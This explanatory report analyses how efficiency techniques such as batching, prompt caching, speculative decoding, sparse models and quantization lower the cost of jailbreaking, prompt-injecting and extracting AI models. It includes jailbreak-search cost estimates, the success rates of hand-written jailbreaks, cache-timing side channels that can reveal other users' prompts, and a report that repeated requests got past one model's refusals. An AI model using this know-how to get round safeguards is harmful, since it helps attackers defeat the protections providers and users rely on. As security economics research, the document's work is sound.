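# How general efficiency research lowers the cost of attacking AI systems

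## What an attack on an AI system costs

Efficiency researchers try to get the same performance from AI systems with less computation, less memory or fewer attempts. Most of the people who benefit are ordinary users, such as a company that wants to spend less on each support email its language model answers, or a phone maker that wants a model that fits on a phone. But attackers use the same chips, models and published methods, so their costs fall too. How far they fall depends on what an attacker has to pay for.

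An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model err or break its rules. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes one in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a sign-recognition system to misread them. The usual attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or document for the model to read.

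Model extraction means querying a model to copy its abilities or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights). For example, someone might send fifty thousand film reviews to a paid service that labels them positive or negative, then train a free substitute on the reviews and labels.

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light extra training. Giving a model a calculator and twenty tries at a maths problem is one example. Developers do this openly. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, reports most scores at the highest effort setting and some with tools. Elicitation matters for attacks because a jailbroken or copied model is only as useful as the performance its user can get from it.

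### Tokens, FLOPs and access

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A query is one request to the model together with its reply. Providers charge by the token, and OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens (text kept from earlier requests) and output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a query with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs seven cents. The price of a query also depends on how long the model reasons before it answers, and the same question can cost far more if it reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists five effort settings, from low to max.

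Computation itself comes in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the standard approximation for running a model:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion FLOPs to process 1,000 tokens. This count doesn't depend on the chip or the seller's margin, so it is a fair scale for comparing attacks. As Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out memory bandwidth, waiting time and how well the work splits across chips. Converting it to dollars requires a factor that varies with the hardware or the contract.

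An attacker can reach a model through a provider or by holding its weights. NIST's *query access* entry defines the first as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations. The provider keeps the weights, sets the price and can monitor the traffic. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights. An attacker who has them pays for hardware instead of tokens and works unmonitored. The attacker can also retrain the model and calculate exactly how each change to an input would shift the output.

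### The cost identity

The cost of any of the three activities breaks down as follows, where the target is the model under attack:

**Total cost = (queries to the target × tokens per query × the target's price per token) + helper models and own hardware + skilled labour + getting and keeping access**

Researchers have focused most on the number of queries. For attacks on classifiers through a provider, NIST calls reducing this number the primary challenge and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Helper models are models the attacker runs alongside the target, such as one that rewrites failed prompts and another that judges whether a reply counts as a success. An attacker who has the target's weights pays for hardware to do the same computation, instead of paying per token.

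Access costs money even where signing up is free. An attacker may need several accounts, a plausible identity, and replacements for accounts the provider closes. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days of data retention by default so that it can monitor its Fable models for safety, diverts many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models, and makes security teams apply for verification if they want fewer restrictions.

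*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives July 2026 estimates of the cost of querying four leading models to find a "universal" jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. The estimate is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried before one works, times the number of attempts per candidate. A candidate can need many attempts, because showing that it works reliably takes 103 test requests at the report's chosen level of confidence. Screening each candidate on eight requests first saves most of the cost. For cyberattacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening lowered the estimate from about $6,200 to $581.

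Across all fields, the search cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found nothing for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure for them, more than $14,200, is a statistical lower bound.

These sums assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the cost of labor. In the same report, 63 of 1,000 candidates that the software assembled at random were universal against Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 candidates that one experienced tester specified by hand, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The tester's yield per candidate was about 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini, so an expert's hours can replace many paid queries.

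This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Suppose a shop hires a tester to find out whether its chatbot will reveal a discount code it was told to keep secret.

| | First attack | Software already written | A year later, same target | A year later, new target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target: 2,000 queries × 3,000 tokens | $60 (at $10 per million) | $60 | $30 (at $5 per million) | $60 (at $10 per million) |
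| Helper models: 12 million tokens | $12 (at $1 per million) | $12 | $1.20 (at $0.10 per million) | $1.20 |
| Labour at $60 an hour | $600 (10 hours) | $60 (1 hour) | $60 | $60 |
| Access | $28 | $28 | $28 | $28 |
| **Total** | **$700** | **$160** | **$119.20** | **$149.20** |

Token prices hardly affect the cost of the first attack, because even free helper models would save less than 2%. Once the software exists, the target's tokens make up more than a third of the cost, so cheaper tokens matter more. Savings inside the brackets multiply, so half as many queries at half the length cost a quarter as much. The four terms are added together, so an attacker who cuts one to zero still pays the other three.

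### The target's price and the quality-adjusted price

The last two columns of the table differ only in the price of the target, and much of the argument about efficiency and attacks depends on that price. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a fixed level of performance on a given date. It falls whenever a cheaper model matches an older, more expensive one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced one such model in June, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI soon cut prices again, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* gives the new rates as $2 and $12 per million input and output tokens for Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the smaller Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cuts to years of improvements in how the company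 builds and serves its models, which count as efficiency research.

All of this helps an attacker with the helper models. A model that rewrites prompts or grades replies only has to be good enough for the job, so the attacker can switch to whichever cheap model is good enough at the time. The attacker can't do this with the target model. Someone who wants to break GPT-6 Astra has to pay Astra's prices of $10 and $50, even though OpenAI sells GPT-6 Sol for a fifth of that and the older GPT-5.3 for $1.75 and $14.

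A target model's price may fall as the model ages, as Terra's did, or stay the same, as the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol's did in the same round of cuts. A cheaper successor also doesn't make its predecessor cheaper to attack. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2 is a different model, and a jailbreak found on Fable 5.1 may not work on it.

How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to hijack a particular company's assistant has to attack the model that company uses, but one who wants harmful help can get it from any model able to give it. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious actors turned away by one model could look for another. For these attackers, the quality-adjusted price applies to the target as well, after a delay. A new model's high price deters them only until a cheaper model has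 the same ability and safeguards that are no harder to break.

### Possible and affordable

Security engineers have long judged a protection by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. There are 456,976 possible passwords of four lower-case letters. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million per second would need less than half a second. Both methods can break the password, but the computer makes the attack practical for more people without anyone having to discover a new flaw.

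Ehghaghi and colleagues bring this idea to language models. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if an attacker can exploit it at a cost the result justifies, and that a defender should aim to push that cost high enough to deter realistic attackers instead of hoping for perfect robustness. The usual measure in the field, the attack success rate, does not record cost. It is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within some limit on queries. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that a jailbreak which works on the first query counts the same as one that uses up the whole allowance, and it proposes a score for each successful attack:

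score = 1 − 0.2 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed)²

An attack that needs every permitted step still scores 0.8, and one that needs half of them scores 0.95. The score is useful for ranking attacks, but it doesn't show whether a student could afford one or only a government could.

Counting the computation an attack uses gives a closer estimate of its cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of jailbreak against a version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 from before its later training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. All three succeeded on every request within ten steps, but to succeed on half the requests, the most demanding jailbreak needed 6.4 times as many FLOPs as the least demanding.

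One can calculate a password's work factor in advance, but one has to measure an AI model's by attacking it because, as NIST notes, no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Such a measurement covers only known attacks, and a better attack may cost less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt step by step to the target's replies, so their $14,200 bound holds only for their pool of candidates. That sum would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group that expects to profit from the attack.

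### More attackers, and stronger ones

When costs fall, do more people become able to attack, or do the existing attackers become more dangerous? In a model that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built for the cost of training AI systems, both happen at once. They write performance *p* as a function of the money invested, *i*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

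The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Their example is an image classifier of a set accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Every actor also gets more performance from the same investment, which they call the performance effect.

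In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe an illustrative case in which a large company reaches a dangerous capability first, then a smaller firm, and finally an individual. By then, the large company has moved well ahead. Heim and Pilz call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and they want governments and leading developers to use it to prepare defences.

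Both effects carry over to attacks if *i* is the attacker's budget and *p* is what the attack achieves against a given target. More people can then afford an attack of a given strength, and each attacker gets more queries and better helper models for the same money. The fit is closest for model extraction, because the attacker trains an AI model, while jailbreakers mostly rent or download one. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that actors can use only AI models they train themselves, but they later relax this assumption by discussing access through a provider and the release of weights.

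An attacker, unlike someone training a model, also faces an opponent. By adding a safeguard, the developer can multiply the number of queries an attack needs and undo years of falling prices. Cheaper computation also does not by itself make a verified account easier to get.

Pilz and colleagues add that where performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop gaining while everyone else catches up. Jailbreaking has a ceiling because an attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time. If $58 is already enough to find a reliable jailbreak for a model, further savings help a rich attacker little and mostly increase the number of attackers. When a model has so far resisted jailbreaking, the first to benefit from cheaper attacks are those who can already spend tens of thousands of dollars trying.

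## How faster serving lowers the price of each attempt

An attacker pays for tokens on every query, so cheaper tokens make every attempt cheaper. Many efficiency researchers work on serving, which means running a trained model for its users, and attackers benefit when the savings lower the token price. A token can cost many times more when a model has one user than when it has a hundred, because with one user the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The number of FLOPs per token is the same in both cases, so counting FLOPs doesn't explain the savings from better serving.

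### Reading 140 gigabytes to write one token

A language model handles a request in two stages, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. For each token it computes a set of numbers that later tokens will need, and it keeps them in a store that engineers call the KV cache, short for keys and values. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time:

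1. The chip reads the model's parameters from memory.
2. It combines them with the newest token and with the KV cache, which covers everything before that token.
3. This gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.
4. The chip adds the keys and values to the store and starts again from step 1.

The chip has to reread the parameters each time because its fast on-chip storage is too small to hold them. A single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.75 GB, while that storage holds about 50 MB, according to Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. This hardly matters during prefill, when the chip applies each parameter it reads to thousands of prompt tokens. But during decode for one user, it applies each parameter once and then discards it. This leaves the arithmetic units idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large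 Language Models* (2026), a review of the hardware.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. The chip reads all of it at each decode step, which produces one token for a single user. If the chip processes requests from 64 users together, it reads the same 140 GB and produces 64 tokens.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, ran a model of this size on four Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Each H100 can read about 3.3 TB per second, so four of them need about 11 milliseconds per step. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for renting each chip, the costs come to:

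| Users at once | Memory read per step | Tokens per second, all users | Chip rental per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 140 GB | 94 | $23.57 |
| 64 | 140 GB | 6,034 | $0.37 |

Real systems are slower than this. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured an H100 at only 27% of its peak memory speed when it served smaller models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, to one user at a time. Epoch AI got 30% when it fitted its own model of serving to 111 measured runs. These losses raise the dollar figures, but a user served alone still pays for a memory read that 64 users could have shared.

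### Batching

In batching, the serving software collects requests from different users and runs one decode step for all of them. The users' KV caches must all fit in the memory left over after the parameters, which limits the batch size. Kwon and colleagues eased that limit in 2023 with PagedAttention, which divides memory into small pages so that less is wasted.

Larger batches make tokens cheaper, but each user waits longer for each token. The *InferenceX Articles* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, compare a large batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow because it stops for everyone. In one configuration, each chip produced about 5,900 tokens per second when every user received 25 per second, but only about 200 when every user received 260. So customers who accept a tenth of the speed can get roughly thirty times as many tokens from the same hardware.

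Erdil gives a formula for the point at which batching stops helping. With short prompts and a model that fits on one chip,

chip-seconds per token = max( pN ÷ bB , 2N ÷ C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can read per second, and C the FLOPs it can perform per second. The time spent reading parameters per request, pN ÷ bB, shrinks as the batch grows, while the time spent on arithmetic per request, 2N ÷ C, stays the same. The two are equal when b = pC ÷ 2B, which for an H100 at 16 bits is about 300 requests. Beyond that, adding requests makes everyone wait longer without saving any chip time per request.

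When prompts are long, larger batches stop helping at a smaller number of users, because the chip must also read each user's own KV cache for every token, and users can't share that read. In Erdil's example, serving Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, requires reading 36 GB of KV cache for each new token once a conversation reaches 100,000 tokens. With more than seven such users, the chip reads more data from the caches than from the parameters. The cache reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens, however large the batch. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 newer chips serving the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 stops gaining from larger batches at about 870 users when prompts run to 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 when they run to 25,000. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured much smaller models and found that reading the KV cache also limited the chip's performance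 at large batch sizes.

### Prefix caching

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's assistant receives the company's instructions ahead of every customer message, and a coding agent resends the whole conversation at each step. Prefix caching, which providers sell as prompt caching, keeps the keys and values for the opening text after a request ends. When another request starts with the same tokens, the system loads the stored keys and values and runs prefill only on the rest. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Zheng and colleagues (2024) and Gim and colleagues (2024).

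In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), Lumer, Nizar and colleagues measured how caching affects the cost of running a web-research agent with 10,000 tokens of instructions. They ran the agent on 40 questions in each setting and turned caching off by putting a random identifier at the start of the prompt. Caching cut the cost by 79–81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 28–41% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reduced the wait for the first token less, by 6–31% in each model's best setting, well short of the 80% that *Silent and Costly* (2026) gives as the most caching can save.

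Some newer models have larger discounts on cached tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists them at a tenth of the normal input price for most models, but at a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges a tenth for GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The match has to be exact from the first token onward. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) notes that a single differing token prevents reuse, so a time stamp at the top of a prompt loses the discount on everything after it. Lumer and colleagues report that providers also set a minimum length, typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and delete stored openings after five minutes to 24 hours. Caching saves nothing on output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on both companies' main models.

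### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding generates several tokens from one read of the large model's parameters, even for a single user. Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. introduced it in 2023. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in a single pass, because it can process the tokens of existing text in parallel, as in prefill.

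If the large model gives a guessed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the software accepts the guess with probability min(1, p ÷ q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. Erdil notes that the output then follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone. A jailbreak should therefore succeed exactly as often with speculative decoding as without it. (Liu and colleagues did see small differences in practice, which they put down to rounding and the order of parallel calculations.)

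If each guess has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft model guesses γ tokens at a time, the average yield per pass is

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and four guesses, the yield is 2.95 tokens. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. The actual speed-up is smaller than the yield, because drafting takes time and checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than producing one.

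That extra arithmetic adds almost no time while the chip is waiting for memory. A large batch leaves the chip little idle capacity, so the gain shrinks. Liu and colleagues measured this in vLLM, serving software that many companies use. On school maths problems, a model with 8 billion parameters ran 1.73 times as fast with speculative decoding at batch size 1, but only 1.21 times as fast at 128. For a 70-billion-parameter model in ordinary chat, the speed-up fell from 1.96 times at batch size 1 to 1.72 times at 32.

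Other measurements range from larger speed-ups to slowdowns. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reached almost five times the speed of plain decoding on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the biggest gains at small batches. *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested coding agents, found a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for one request at a time and a slowdown once batches exceeded 32. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that the slowdown starts at smaller batches on the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, than on the A100, a data-centre chip. Larger batches do not always reduce the gain. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gained more at large batch sizes than at small ones.

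Speculative decoding mostly speeds up token generation, which is less useful to an attacker than to a chat user. In Erdil's model of the largest Llama 3.1, it raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. An attacker who runs a model privately, one request at a time, would get the full speed-up, but someone with thousands of attempts can usually save more by running them as a batch.

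### Sparse models

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a sparse model with 744 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a dense model of that size would read 744 GB per token for a single user, while SemiAnalysis puts GLM-5's figure at about 42 GB.

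In a large batch, the saving on reading disappears. Different users' tokens go to different experts, and between them they need nearly all of the model. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 assumes that the chips read all trillion parameters at every step. The saving on arithmetic remains, because each token still passes through only its own experts. But with so little arithmetic for each byte read, a sparse model needs a far larger batch to keep the chips busy. Erdil compares two models at the settings that the analysis treats as the best balance of speed and cost:

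| | DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests in the batch | 247 | 58 |
| Chips | 54 | 8 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 116 | 61 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.10 | $1.31 |

The sparse model is the larger of the two, yet it is cheaper and almost twice as fast. A provider that doesn't need that speed can cut the cost much further. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, a group that develops open serving software, reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, that is about 20 cents per million tokens, not counting the machines that handle prefill.

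Few attackers could match this on their own machines. *BOOST* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 takes up 670 GB, plus 1 GB for each user with a 32,000-token context. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so the model doesn't fit on them without quantization. The operator also needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to justify the cost of the hardware. Sparse models therefore make attacks cheaper mainly by lowering what large providers charge.

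### Why an attack costs less per token than a chat

The techniques that make tokens cheap suit automated attacks, which send thousands of similar prompts and can often wait until the next morning for answers. A chat user, by contrast, asks something new and wants the answer within seconds. The techniques also suit red-teaming runs, in which testers attack a model with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, because these runs can often wait too.

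Anthropic halves its prices for customers who submit requests in bulk and let the company choose when to process them. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that OpenAI offers the same discount. Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which delivers output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. A million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $20 in bulk, $40 normally and $80 in fast mode.

Bulk and caching discounts multiply together. Suppose a company hires testers to send 10,000 prompts to its assistant, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. Each request starts with the same 8,000 tokens of company instructions, adds 200 tokens of new text and gets a 300-token reply.

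| | Shared opening | New text | Replies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard price | $320 | $8 | $60 | **$388** |
| With caching | $16 | $8 | $60 | **$84** |
| In bulk | $160 | $4 | $30 | **$194** |
| Both | $8 | $4 | $30 | **$42** |

Someone who needed immediate answers about 10,000 unrelated documents of the same length would pay the full $388. Customers chatting with the assistant also share its opening instructions, so the company can serve them for about $84, but it can't ask them to wait overnight. The testers can get close to $42 but may not quite reach it, because storing the opening costs a little extra and some bulk requests may miss the cache. Replies make up most of the remaining cost, so the saving is smaller when the model reasons at length.

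Logs from real services are also evidence that automated users benefit most from caching. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most requests reuse either nearly all of their prompt or almost none of it. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) examined two sets of traffic at a large cloud provider. In the set from business customers, 97% of the reuse came from single-turn requests, and 4% of user requests accounted for more than 90% of the reuse. A program that fills in one template over and over would produce this pattern, and many automated attacks work that way. Such a program also sends its next request before the stored opening of the prompt expires, which a person who takes a break may not do.

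How much an attacker saves depends on the type of attack. Someone searching through randomly assembled jailbreaks, as FAR.AI did, can send requests in bulk because none depends on an earlier reply. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal has to wait for every reply, so bulk processing could stretch the attack over days. Someone copying a film-review classifier can get the full bulk discount but has little to cache, because each request contains a different review. In capability elicitation, twenty attempts at one maths problem share the entire prompt, so it can be cached.

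None of these studies measured attack traffic, so the size of the attacker's advantage is calculated from list prices. The discounts also don't remove the limits on access. Anthropic limits how many requests an account can make, and new accounts start at the lowest tier.

### What the provider keeps

The techniques lower what a provider spends, but an attacker pays what the provider charges, which can be much higher. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the daily cost of its chips at $87,072. A day's traffic, if all billed at the prices of its R1 model, would have brought in $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The chips would have used up about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Real revenue was lower, because DeepSeek charged less for its V3 model, gave discounts at night and made its website and app free.

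Any company with the hardware can serve an open-weight model, and this competition narrows the gap between price and serving cost. Erdil estimated that sellers of two Llama 3 models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Outsiders can only guess at the gap for closed models. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the previous quarter. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't measure the margin on a token.

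AI companies cut prices both because more efficient serving lowers their costs and because competitors put pressure on them. OpenAI gave efficiency as its reason for cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. But Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

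*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices have fallen less for models with open licences than for models overall, and suggests that market dynamics may explain some of the difference. If sellers of open models already charge close to cost, part of the overall fall came from lower profit margins, and price declines overstate technical progress.

An attacker can switch helper models but not the target, so the provider's margin matters most on the target. The owner of a closed target can keep the savings from faster serving for as long as customers will pay the existing price. Pricing can also favour the attacker. For most of its recent models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, although long contexts cost more to serve. An attacker who relies on very long prompts may therefore pay less than other customers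 relative to the cost of serving them.

### What response times give away

Prefix caching makes a reply start sooner if someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. When all of a provider's customers share one cache, a quick reply is evidence of what another customer wrote. Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent text from one account, then used a second account to compare response times for matching text and new text. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache between customers in different organisations.

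OpenAI was among the seven, though the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. Gu and colleagues found sharing only within an organisation for the chat models they tested at OpenAI and Anthropic. The timings also indicated that OpenAI's search model used a decoder-only design, which the company hadn't made public. A fast response only confirms an attacker's guess about how someone's prompt begins, so standard forms and templates are more exposed than free writing because they are easier to guess.

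Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or documenting how their caches work. Separate caches protect other customers' text, but they hardly raise the cost of an automated attack, because the attacker mostly reuses prompt openings from the same account.

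Speculative decoding could also leak information through timing. Predictable text arrives faster because the large model accepts more of the draft model's guesses. Liu and colleagues found that acceptance varies widely within a reply and between types of task. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not necessarily their timing, so someone watching the connection might learn something about the content. A provider can prevent this by sending tokens at a steady pace, but this loses some of the speed.

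## How smaller and compressed models move attacks onto private hardware

A provider that finds a cheaper way to serve a model can keep the savings instead of lowering its prices, and it still decides who may use the model. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware get the savings themselves and don't need a provider's permission. For years, few people could run a capable model this way because its parameters didn't fit in the memory of any machine they could afford. Developers have since learned to train small models that match older, larger ones, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). They have also learned to store the same parameters in less memory, mostly through quantization.

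### Rounding parameters to fewer bits

Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest of a much smaller set of values. At 4 bits there are only 16. A simple version works on one small block of parameters at a time:

1. Take the largest parameter in the block, ignoring minus signs, and divide it by 7. The result is the block's scale.
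2. Divide every parameter by the scale and round to a whole number between −7 and 7.
3. Store the whole numbers at 4 bits each, and the scale once for the block.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to recover an approximate parameter.

Two invented blocks show when this works:

| | Parameters | Scale | Stored | Recovered |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Ordinary block | 0.70, −0.32, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.1 | 7, −3, 0, 1 | 0.70, −0.30, 0, 0.10 |
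| Block with an outlier | 7.00, −0.32, 0.04, 0.11 | 1.0 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 7.00, 0, 0, 0 |

In the ordinary block, no parameter changes by more than 0.05, half the scale. The model stays mostly accurate despite such errors because it computes each intermediate value by adding thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent, 10,000 of them add up to only about 100 times the size of a typical one.

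In the second block, one large parameter stretches the scale so far that its neighbours round to zero. Smaller blocks limit this but need more scales. Each bit removed also roughly doubles the largest possible rounding error.

Engineers therefore often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version of the sparse model DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its experts' parameters at about 2 bits and the more sensitive layers at 8 bits. This shrinks the 284-billion-parameter model to 80.8 GB, small enough for a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

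According to the same article, 4-bit rounding lowers a dense model's score by an estimated 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. The 2-bit mixture loses slightly more. The best laptop models scored 46 and 47 on the index in May 2026. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format from the start, so a private copy of that model loses essentially nothing.

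### Fitting 32 billion parameters on a gaming card

The memory needed to store a model's parameters, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB at 16 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory, which is enough for the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

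The card also needs room for the KV cache and the software that runs the model:

memory needed = parameters + KV cache + overhead

Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than 4 bits, because real 4-bit formats store extra information such as the scales. It adds about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB of overhead. The 32-billion-parameter model needs about 26 GB in total, and the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters. If the 32-billion-parameter model reasons for 20,000 tokens, its cache grows to about 16 GB and the total to 35 GB, which no longer fits. The user must choose a smaller model, limit its reasoning or compress the cache too.

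Fewer bits also make a private model faster, because the chip has less to read for each token. The newest MacBook Pro in the Hugging Face article reads 614 GB per second. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so the laptop could produce at most about 40 tokens per second, compared with 11 at 16 bits.

Software can also keep part of a model outside fast memory and fetch it when needed. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model in 25 GB of memory, though slowly. That might suit someone who wants a single answer, but probably not an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.

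### What the attacker escapes

Private hardware doesn't always save money. A $2,500 card that wrote 50 tokens per second around the clock for two years would produce about 3.2 billion tokens, at 79 cents per million before electricity. Output from GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1.20 per million. At only two hours of use a day, the card's cost rises to $9.51 per million. Batching lowers the cost per token for an attacker who can run many attempts at once.

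The larger benefit for attackers is that no provider controls their use of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a closed developer can do about misuse: detect and disrupt it, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options for that model. The access term in the cost identity then shrinks to little more than the price of a download.

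When the target is a closed model, an attacker can run only the helper models on private hardware, but those helpers can write and grade jailbreaks without anyone watching. An attacker who just wants help with something harmful can use an open-weight model instead, if one is good enough.

Such an attacker may not need a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused some cyber tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

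### How far private models lag behind

An attacker who runs a model on private hardware instead of using a provider usually has to accept a weaker one. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured this gap for a single gaming card. It compared the trend in scores for the best open models that would fit on Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, when stored at 4 bits, with the trend for the best models of any kind. The small models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and just over seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, they were 12.4 months behind.

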